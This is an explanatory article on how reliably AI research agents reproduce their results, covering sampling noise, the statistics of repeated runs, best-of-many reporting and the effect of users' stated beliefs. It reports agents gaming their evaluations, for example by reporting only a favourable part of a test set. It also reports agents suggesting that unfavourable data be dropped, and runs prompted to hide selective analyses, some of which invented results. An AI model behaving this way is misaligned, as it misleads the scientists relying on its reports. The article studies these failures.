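# Robustness and reproducibility of AI research agents

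## AI research agents and what it means for their results to hold up

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out experiments or analyses over many steps with little human direction. A scientist gives it a question and some means of answering it, such as a dataset, a computer to run code on, or a laboratory robot. The agent plans the work, does it, analyses the results and writes up a conclusion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies a system as an agent rather than a tool if it chooses the next action itself in at least one stage of the research.

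*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea of an AI research agent to Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Most agents today instead rely on a large language model, which can write code and operate software in almost any field but does not always produce the same output from the same request.

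Whether results hold up matters more as agents do more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how much of the company's own research its agents finish alone. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. An agent that finishes a task unaided could also reach a different conclusion on a second attempt.

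### One run, step by step

Suppose a scientist gives an agent a table of patient records and asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure more in older patients than in younger ones. The agent plans to clean the data, compare age groups, and test the difference. It writes a short program for the first step and runs it, but gets an error because some ages are missing. The agent reads the error message, changes the program to drop those records, and runs it again. This time the program returns a table of averages, and the agent decides whether to test further or stop. When it stops, it writes a report.

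Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the same loop more formally. At each round the agent has a state, S, which contains the goal, the conversation so far, any stored or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model turns the state into text, Y. Ordinary software reads that text and extracts an action, A, such as a command to run. The outside world returns an observation, O, and the software adds it to the state:

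S → Y → A → O → next S

The observation depends on both the action and the world at that moment, so the same command can return different results on different days. Because each new state contains everything that came before, an early difference remains in every later state.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from instructions to final report. Its trace is the full record of the agent's written reasoning, commands, code and tool outputs. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had released the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

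### The model, the software around it and the laboratory

The base model is the language model that decides what to do at each step. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that any reported result belongs to a whole configuration: the model, the scaffold (which they call the harness), the environment in which it acts, and the user who set the goal. It is a mistake to credit a result to the model alone, as people often do ("GPT solved it").

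The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models, each with two scaffolds, on 500 real software faults, and repeated every configuration ten times. Repairing software is not research, but the agent works in the same loop. One model, Devstral-2, fixed an average of 63.5% of the faults with a minimal scaffold that the team had written, but only 34.9% with a scaffold that had more features. A tester who changes the scaffold is therefore testing a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

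Some agents work only on computers, where they search the literature, write code, run simulations and analyse existing data. Others control laboratory equipment. Coscientist, an early example that King describes, used a language model to search instrument documentation, write robot-control code and carry out chemical reactions. King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for a system that runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed loop, using each set of results to choose the next experiment.

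A tester can usually return a computer to its starting state, using a saved copy of the files and software, so a second run begins from the same place as the first. This is harder in a laboratory, where an experiment uses up its reagents. Zhu and Cai list sensing uncertainty, movement errors and wear among the complications that physical systems add, along with consequences that can't always be reversed. Laboratory work has the advantage of testing claims about a chemical on the chemical itself, but the test is only as reliable as the measurement. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported synthesizing dozens of new compounds and later drew criticism over how it had identified them.

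### Repeatability, reproducibility and robustness

King separates three properties of a scientific result. A result is *repeatable* when measurements agree under nearly identical conditions, with the same people using the same method, laboratory, equipment and materials within a short time. It is *reproducible* when it stays consistent after a relevant change, such as a different operator, laboratory or instrument, or independently prepared material. It is *robust* when the conclusion remains valid across a stated range of experimental conditions, biological systems or analysis choices.

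Other fields use the words differently. In machine learning, *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "reproducibility" when a different team obtains the results from the original code and data. The computing society ACM, quoted in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), uses "replicability" when a different team uses a different set-up. Measurement science is closer to King because its definition, listed in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), depends on whether the conditions stay the same or change.

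How many findings hold up can depend heavily on which of King's terms is applied. Eve, Adam's successor, tested claims from the cancer literature with two experimental teams and different breast-cancer cell lines. The tests gave significant evidence of repeatability for 43 claims, but of reproducibility or robustness for only 22.

When applied to an AI research agent's work, "stable" can describe the agent or the finding. *Rethinking Reproducibility in the Classical (HPC)-Quantum Era* (2026) makes a similar distinction for computational science in general. In that paper, a procedure is robust if it keeps working despite small changes in its inputs or conditions, while a result is robust if different and independent methods converge on it.

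Stable behaviour and a stable finding can each occur without the other. For example, the agent with the patient records might write almost the same program in ten runs out of ten and report the same age difference to the third decimal place, but the difference might disappear when the scientist supplies records from a second hospital. King makes a similar point about laboratory work, where a robot can repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision.

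Ten runs of an agent may behave differently and still reach the same finding. One might fit a regression, another might sort patients into age bands, a third might match each older patient with a similar younger one, and two might crash and restart. If all ten still find a larger effect in older patients, that is more reassuring than agreement among ten identical runs. How much more depends on how independent the ten analyses are. King warns that a shared software defect could lead several laboratories to reproduce the same artefact. Ten runs of one base model share all of its training, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement among ten scientists who have never met.

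### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is random sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring token. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring token has a 64% chance of selection at a temperature of 1, 45% at 2, and 87% at 0.5. Even at 87%, an agent that made twenty such choices in a row would pick the top-scoring token every time in only about 6% of runs (0.869 to the power of 20).

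A different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it may change a command. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries look nearly identical, but every later number is calculated from a different set of records. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

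The random draws in sampling come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, or seed. A tester who fully controls the machine can therefore repeat a sampled run exactly. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that does this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor.

Runs still differ when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding, and makes no random draw. Computers round numbers after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). This usually has no noticeable effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores highest. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a tiny numerical difference changes the next word of a sentence from "eggs" to "butter", and the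 rest of the text then follows from the new word.

The order of the arithmetic often changes because of other people's traffic. Commercial services process requests from many customers together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the calculation. Horace He and colleagues made this case in "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, they call varying load the primary reason that nearly all such services give inconsistent output. The experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also suggested that spreading a model over more graphics processors makes its output less consistent, while more precise 32-bit arithmetic curbs the rounding errors.

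These effects are large enough to change a test score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B through ten rounds with the same settings, including one scaffold and a temperature of zero, and it fixed between 19.8% and 25.2% of the faults. Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. A tester who chose zero for consistency would have lost about a third of the agent's successes and still not have had identical runs.

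Results can also vary for reasons unrelated to how the model picks its words. A provider can update a model or change the servers behind it, and some companies that let customers set a seed promise only to try to keep outputs consistent. If an update happens halfway through a trial, the trial compares two agents. An agent that searches the web may find a page in May that was not there in April, even with the same seed. A slow database may cause a time-out, which makes the scaffold run a different branch of its code. Hydari and Iqbal advise saving the search results and tool outputs and replaying them, because otherwise the second run is not the same experiment.

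Physical work also adds noise. King gives the example of a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres that dispenses a different volume because its calibration has drifted, a tip has blocked or liquid has evaporated. A record of the commands would show nothing wrong, so King wants the record to include the measured outcome as well. Instructions can also be vague. One published yeast protocol calls for incubation "with shaking overnight at 30 °C", but overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and shaking could mean 20 revolutions a minute or 400. Two agents could both follow that protocol and grow cells in quite different states.

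### What a tester asks

The first question is whether the result recurs when the tester repeats the run with everything relevant held the same. The tester counts how often the same conclusion comes back. Zhu and Cai point out that a single completed run can show that something is feasible without showing how reliable it is. A stricter measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

The next question is whether the result holds elsewhere. To test this, the tester deliberately changes the wording of the request, the dataset, the instrument or the laboratory. An agent can do perfectly on the first question and fail this one, as happened at the second hospital.

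The last check is whether the agent's explanation of the result is also right. Suppose the age difference appears at both hospitals after all, and in every run. The agent explains that ageing kidneys clear the drug more slowly, but its tables show that doctors at both hospitals gave older patients higher doses. This is a case of Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism, because the result holds but the agent's own data contradict its explanation. A doctor who believed the explanation would expect an older patient to respond more strongly than a younger one to the same dose, which nothing in the records supports.

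## Why one successful run is weak evidence

Suppose the agent with the patient records runs once, reports that the drug works better in older patients, and is right. The scientist knows that the agent can reach the answer, but has little idea how often it would. An agent that is right nine times in ten is only three times as likely to produce that one success as an agent that is right three times in ten. After ten successes in a row, the ratio is about 59,000 (3 to the power of 10), and the scientist could safely rule out the lower success rate.

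### How many runs it takes

A confidence interval is a range of success rates that fit the runs so far. The exact version, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the same probabilities as repeated tosses of a biased coin. If all n runs succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate p at which such a streak would have only a 2.5% chance:

p^n = 0.025

One success in one run is compatible with an agent that fails 39 times in 40, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 2.5%. More runs narrow the interval, but slowly.

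| Successes | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 59 of 59 | 94% to 100% |

A tester who only wants to rule out a low success rate can use a one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% risk at the lower end. Supporting a rate of at least 95% then takes 59 runs without a failure. An agent with a success rate of exactly 95% would succeed 59 times in a row only 4.8% of the time, and 58 times in a row 5.1% of the time. If one run fails, the tester needs 93 runs in total. With no failures, a target of 90% takes 29 runs and a target of 99% takes 299.

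Few teams have enough computing power to run a research agent 59 times. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) gave each agent eight high-end graphics processors for 12 hours per run. At that rate, testing one agent on one task 59 times would take 5,664 processor-hours.

The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester fixes the random seed and replays a run ten times, the results amount to only one observation. In real research there is no answer key, so the tester counts how many later runs agree with the first. The first run doesn't count because it agrees with itself by definition, so ten matching runs give nine agreements out of nine, and the lower limit drops from 69% to 66%.

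The interval also applies only to the task that the agent repeated. Fifty-nine successes on 59 different tasks would support a high average success rate for tasks of that kind, but the agent would still have attempted each task only once.

### Average success and success every time

Most benchmarks report the average share of tasks that an agent completes, but two agents with the same average can behave very differently. For example, two agents could both average 80% on five tasks. One might have an 80% chance of completing each task, while the other always completes the same four and never completes the fifth.

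Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, while the more lenient pass@k is the chance that at least one does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds outcome consistency, which equals 1 on a task where the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 where it succeeds half the time. The tester calculates each measure for each task from the task's success rate, p, and then averages over tasks.

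| Measure | Formula for one task | Even agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | p | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 1 − (1 − p)^5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | p^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 0.36 | 1 |

The even agent is better if someone will check five attempts and keep a good one, since all five fail only about three times in 10,000. If every result goes straight into a report, the split agent is easier to use because it fails on only one task, which users can learn to avoid.

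The fifth power should be taken for each task before averaging across tasks. Raising the average score to the fifth power would give 33% for both agents, which is far too low for the split one. Small samples cause errors in the other direction. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on one task, raising 0.8 to the fifth power again gives 33%, but this tends to overstate pass^5. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs that include no failure. The ten runs contain 252 such sets, and 56 of them have no failure, so the estimate is 22%.

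Using few runs also inflates outcome consistency. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of zero, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes all end the same way. The score measures only whether outcomes repeat, so an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

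Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, for a total of more than 14,000 runs, not counting runs with deliberate disturbances. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Of the tasks, 165 came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other 26 came from τ-bench, in which the agent acts as an airline customer-service worker and changes bookings or issues refunds. These 26 were left from an original set of 50 after earlier researchers found errors in the other 24.

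The team set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load.

The team then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. At the end of each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model also searched the τ-bench runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount, and graded how serious each one was.

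Rabanser and colleagues used these measurements to compute twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They excluded safety because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. From run to run, the agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order, and the amount of compute they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

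Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, and were often less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but not by as much as their lead in accuracy would imply. Harder tasks made some models less consistent and others more so. A model that fails the hardest tasks every time counts as consistent on them, which is another reason to read consistency alongside the success rate.

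Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the task did more damage, and how much varied greatly between models.

A scientist with only one run can rely only partly on the agent's own confidence. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' did. But on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, and for some of the newest models it had become worse. An agent's stated confidence of 70% can match its average success rate and still give no useful sign of whether a particular run succeeded.

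These tasks are general, not scientific. No agent in the study designed an experiment or weighed conflicting data, and each benchmark had only one scaffold. The results may also overstate the agents' consistency, because some models are more accurate at a higher temperature than the study used, and they would vary more at that setting. Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the inconsistency. When the team dropped the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Research is at least as open-ended as GAIA, where reliability barely changed, so there is little reason to expect research agents to do better.

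### Reporting the best of many runs

Repeating a run doesn't help much if the report includes only the best attempt. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, ran each agent three times per task and listed the best score among the runs that produced a valid submission. The listed score therefore doesn't show whether an agent succeeded once or all three times.

The best of several scores is too high on average, even if every run is valid. If ten methods are equally good and their scores differ only through random noise, the method with the most favourable noise comes top. If the noise follows a bell curve, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The excess is 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three and 2.5 for the best of a hundred. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of ten would appear about three points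 better than it is, and on average this advantage would disappear in a second run.

If some methods really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if the true differences between methods are as large as the noise, about half of the winner's lead over the average should remain in a second run. A tester can't tell from the best score alone how much of the lead is real, and also needs to know how many attempts there were and how widely their scores varied.

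The same selection happens within a single run. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, each agent received the code and data behind a published scientific model and tried to improve on its accuracy. The agent could see training data and usually a validation set, which it used to compare its attempts. A separate agent scored the final model on hidden test data.

In one of two extended experiments, OpenAI's Codex had three days to improve a model that forecasts carbon in forests. Codex combined predictions from a pool of 1,449 candidates, adding whichever one reduced the error most on the validation set, and cut the validation error by 37%. On the test data, the error was 25% higher than the original model's. Part of that gap arises because the validation figure is for the combined predictions, while the test figure is for a single model. Claude Opus ended its own three-day run with one model,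 which improved on the original by 12% on the validation data and 8.8% on the test data.

Leaving out failed runs inflates a score too. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini often finished without saving a testable model, so Zhong and colleagues repeated the run until it did. Gemini produced a usable model on the first attempt for 13 of the 20 benchmarks, on the second for four, on the third for two and on the fifth for one, so its 20 scores took 32 runs. Its 14% gain in cleaning up signals from a dark-matter experiment, the highest of any agent, came on the fifth attempt. Zhong and colleagues disclose this and say that it probably inflates Gemini's average.

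A best-of-many result can still support a negative conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even the best efforts of recent frontier models reached 15% of SDPO's performance gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

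Because 15% was the best result, a typical attempt did no better and probably did worse. This strengthens Owen and Bye's answer to their own question, "not yet", since even the luckiest attempt fell far short. A best result of 15% doesn't mean the next run will also get 15% of the way. The comparison also involves only one human technique, so it can't show how the models would do on others.

### What happened when research agents ran again

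A benchmark with many tasks doesn't show repeatability if each agent tries each task only once. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) contains 80 simulated systems whose governing equations are hidden from the agent. One is a small ecology in which two populations compete through resources the agent can't see. The agent buys experiments from a limited budget, proposes equations, and passes if its final model predicts experiments it has never seen, including ones with unfamiliar starting conditions, interventions and much longer runs.

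GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The seven other models solved between 17 and 24, too close together for the statistical tests to separate. Each score counts one investigation per system, so a score of 48 could come from an agent that always solves the same 48 systems or from one with a 60% chance of solving each system. With five runs per system, the first agent would have a pass^5 (the share of systems solved in all five runs) of 60%, and the second would have a pass^5 of about 8%.

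Zhong and colleagues chose six of their benchmarks and repeated the whole Claude Opus 4.6 run three times on each. The figures below are percentage improvements over the published model, with the originally reported run first.

| Benchmark and subject | Improvement in each of four runs (%) |
|---|---|
| ATAT, classifying changing objects in the sky | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 |
| DART-Eval, predicting the activity of DNA regions | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 |
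| TIDMAD, cleaning up dark-matter signals | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 |
| CheMixHub, predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 |
| Mars-Bench, finding features in images of Mars | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 |
| PFDelta, predicting power flow in electricity grids | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 |

Five of the six barely change between runs. In those cases the agent relied on ordinary engineering, such as switching to a stronger image-recognition model for Mars-Bench, and found much the same improvements each time. PFDelta depended on the agent realising that it could build the physical error measure into the training objective, which it did in only two of four runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 7% to 93%, so these runs give little idea of how often the agent would have this insight.

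The result on one benchmark can also change a ranking. Claude Opus averaged 10.4% across all 20 benchmarks and Claude Sonnet averaged 9.6%. If Opus's weakest run on the PFDelta benchmark had been reported, Opus would have averaged 8.7% and come second. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues do not treat their averages as a leaderboard.

The gains were steadier in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), which compared a team of cooperating agents with a single agent. Both started from Kermut, an existing method for predicting how mutations affect a protein, and tried to improve it on data about how the coronavirus spike protein binds to human cells. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the mutations. Over three runs each, with the same number of experiments, the team scored 0.838 ± 0.004 and the single agent scored 0.809 ± 0.006. The gap of 0.029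 is nearly five times the larger margin, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few runs.

Gao and colleagues then analysed the best of the team's runs. Choosing the best run made little difference here, because the improved method's headline score of 0.840 is only 0.002 above the average of the three runs. They also applied the winning method, unchanged, to a standard set of 217 protein datasets, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. Testing on new data in this way is the best protection against selecting a run that scored well by luck.

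The system runs a smaller version of the same check while it works. If a change improves the score by no more than the usual noise, the agents retrain the model from a second random seed before adopting the change.

None of these repeats shows at which stage the runs diverge. Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, using an agent that analyses light from tiny defects in crystals. The defects act as single emitters of light, and physicists hope to use them in quantum devices. A scientist describes the experiment in one document. The agent then searches the literature, writes a research plan and the code, and carries out the analysis.

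For each of two experiments, the team had the agent write 30 separate plans from the same document and measured how much each pair overlapped. The F1 score they used is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both lists. Two plans that each propose five physical models and have three in common would score 0.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the base model, the average overlap in physical models was 0.64 for an experiment on defects in diamond and 0.84 for one on silicon carbide. The average overlap in analysis methods was 0.58 and 0.66, respectively. The newer Claude Fable 5 scored about the same, between 0.61 and 0.86.

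The papers the agent read varied even more, with an overlap of 0.30 to 0.41, which may explain part of the difference between plans. But nearly every plan for the diamond experiment included models with one, two and three emitters, so the two-emitter model that the agent eventually favoured was almost always among the candidates.

The team next fixed one plan per experiment and had the agent run the analysis 35 times. The results now agreed closely. For the diamond experiment, the middle half of the values for each physical quantity spanned less than 1.8% of the median. For silicon carbide, the spread was less than 0.06%, apart from a few outliers. The values for the dimmer of the two emitters in diamond were less certain and fell into two clusters, perhaps because the signal was too weak to determine a single answer.

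The 35 analyses all started from the same plan, and the agent has much of its freedom in choosing that plan. On their own, the analyses would make the agent seem almost perfectly repeatable because they leave out that choice. Measuring how often the whole process reaches the same conclusion requires starting each repeat from the scientist's document.

### When one success is enough

A good objection to counting failed runs is that science needs to make a discovery only once, and earlier failed attempts don't count against a correct proof. Zhong and colleagues take this view of their own results and care most about whether the best run brings a new insight. On this view, pass@k is the right measure, and failed runs are an expected part of the process.

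One successful run can be strong evidence when someone can check the output easily and without relying on the agent. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a valid proof is valid even if a thousand earlier attempts failed. The same applies to many mathematical objects. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports using an agent to search for such objects and improving on the published record for four open problems in quantum information. One result is a circuit of 44 gates in six layers that prepares a particular error-corrected quantum state. The best earlier circuits needed 44 gates in eight layers or 45 in seven.

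Ganesan deposited the quantum results in a public archive with their data and code. Anyone can simulate the circuit with a program that the agent didn't write and check whether it produces the right state. The result of that check doesn't depend on how many runs it took to find the circuit. Picking the best of many circuits doesn't inflate the result either, because there is no noise in a count of a circuit's gates.

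The number of runs matters for a claim about the agent. Ganesan also reports four problems on which the system made no improvement, and three fully autonomous runs that only tied the existing record. A reader who saw only the four successes would have a poor idea of what to expect from the next problem. In PFDelta, the improved power-flow model from the best run is useful to a grid engineer who can test it on new data, whatever happened in the other three runs, but showing that Claude Opus can find such insights reliably would take many more runs.

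The check used to score a run also has to be right. On four occasions, agents in Ganesan's system found ways to score well without solving the problem, usually within a single round of attempts. In one of the autonomous runs, an agent had written the scoring program itself, the score pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. In a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues, agents worked on unmodified published code with access to the evaluation, and they gamed it in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set. After the team moved the test data out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent do the scoring, its auditors found no gaming.

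Some discoveries that look checkable can only be partly checked. Ganesan's system also searched measurements of starlight for the small, regular dips that a passing planet causes, and it found one candidate at about three standard deviations. About one in a thousand independent stretches of pure noise would reach that level by chance. The system tested its candidates against later observations that the agents hadn't seen, which is a useful safeguard, but Ganesan still describes this one as unconfirmed. More telescope time could settle whether it is a planet, but would cost far more than running a program.

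The objection fails when the run itself is the evidence. The emitters that Kleidermacher and colleagues studied sit inside the crystal and cannot be seen with the microscope, so the case for there being two rests on the analysis. The statistics favoured three or four emitters, but the agent rejected those models because they implied flashes of light too short for the instrument to measure. That was sensible, but the agent might decide differently in another run, and no output could be checked on its own to show which run was right. The earlier human analysis of the same data and the repeated runs provide some support.

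The scientist with the patient records also can't verify the claim that the drug works better in older patients by inspecting it, and a new trial would take years. Suppose the drug works equally well in both age groups, and the agent tries ten independent analyses, each with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one of them shows a difference is about 40%. If the agent reports only that one, the scientist sees a single successful run.

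## How the user's instructions change the conclusion

Suppose two scientists give the same agent the same patient records and ask whether a drug works better in older patients. One of them adds that earlier trials suggest it does. The agent may give them different answers, because the question leaves many choices open and the added sentence can influence how the agent makes them.

### How one dataset leads to several answers

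The agent first decides which records to exclude. Some patients missed their last visit, and a few have blood pressures so high that they may be typing errors. It then chooses covariates, the variables the analysis adjusts for, such as sex, weight and dose. Next, it chooses a model, which could treat age as a continuous number or split the patients at 65. Finally, it estimates the margin of error. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care, so counting each one as independent evidence will make the margin too small.

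The standard error can change the conclusion even when the estimated effect stays the same. For example, an agent might estimate that the drug lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg more in older patients. With a standard error of 1.2, the difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the agent accounts for some patients sharing a doctor and the standard error rises to 1.8, the same difference is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the agent reports no significant effect.

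Researchers call each of these choices a fork and each complete path through the forks a specification. Four forks with three options each give 81 specifications.

Human analysts disagree for the same reason. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (described in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the original data. 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, within a set tolerance.

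In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six questions about it. One question was how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both measures are reasonable, and the user had not said which one to use.

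Written peer reviews by the agents left the spread almost unchanged. When Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank a great deal, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. A tester who wants to count agreeing runs as evidence should therefore keep the agents from seeing each other's work.

### Asking for a particular result

Bertran and colleagues measured how much a user's instructions can change an agent's conclusion. They used three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and American election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely. For each dataset, the team fixed the exact quantity to estimate so that agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things. The agents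 chose everything else, including exclusions, covariates and model.

Two language models from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family did the analyses, each under five sets of instructions called personas. An AI judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria, then read the full trace of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong target quantity or missing error estimates. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

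| Persona | What the instructions added | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a manuscript depends on this analysis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive analysis that is still defensible | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Do the same, by any means, and keep quiet about the exercise in the report | 57% |

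With all four models, a larger share of runs supported the hypothesis under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The difference between the negative and positive personas, which told the agent what to expect but not what to find, was much smaller.

The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that had done the analyses, and Bertran and colleagues consider it an open question how to evaluate such judges.

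Few users would write instructions as blunt as "I don't care how", but agents can infer the same wish from ordinary conversation. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run trials comparing two versions of a product. In a number of sessions with people who wanted positive results, the agent suggested dropping data from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results.

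### Stating a belief without asking for anything

Two other studies found that a stated belief can strongly affect an agent's conclusion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing views on four disputed questions, one of which was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent read a short paragraph stating its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody asked for a particular result. The agent then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, checking the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 to report.

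Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects on welfare support, and agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in an earlier study of the same data. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round and grew with each later round, and their final choice of model widened it further.

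In the traces, two agents with opposite beliefs both found that welfare support was slightly lower where there were more immigrants. One treated this as its answer. The other attributed this to differences between countries and adjusted for them, which is a reasonable choice. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31.

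Belief mattered much more in Miao and colleagues' study than in Bertran and colleagues'. A likely reason is that Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 models before reporting one, whereas an agent that fits one sensible model and stops has little opportunity to favour its own side. The fixed target quantity in Bertran and colleagues' study is a less likely reason, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they fixed it too. If the number of models tried explains the difference, a stated belief becomes more of a problem as agents get more computing time to explore.

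Neither study can show which conclusions were wrong, because nobody knows the true answers. Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* by simulating the data. Each agent received 700 months of investment returns and eight other series, at most one of which helped to forecast the returns. The agent had to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat the historical average in later months.

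Liu ran each agent on the same 160 samples with three versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one added a sentence saying that prior research pointed to a genuine signal, and one added a sentence saying that success was very unlikely.

| Model | Predicted success after the sceptical sentence | Neutral | After the optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
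| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
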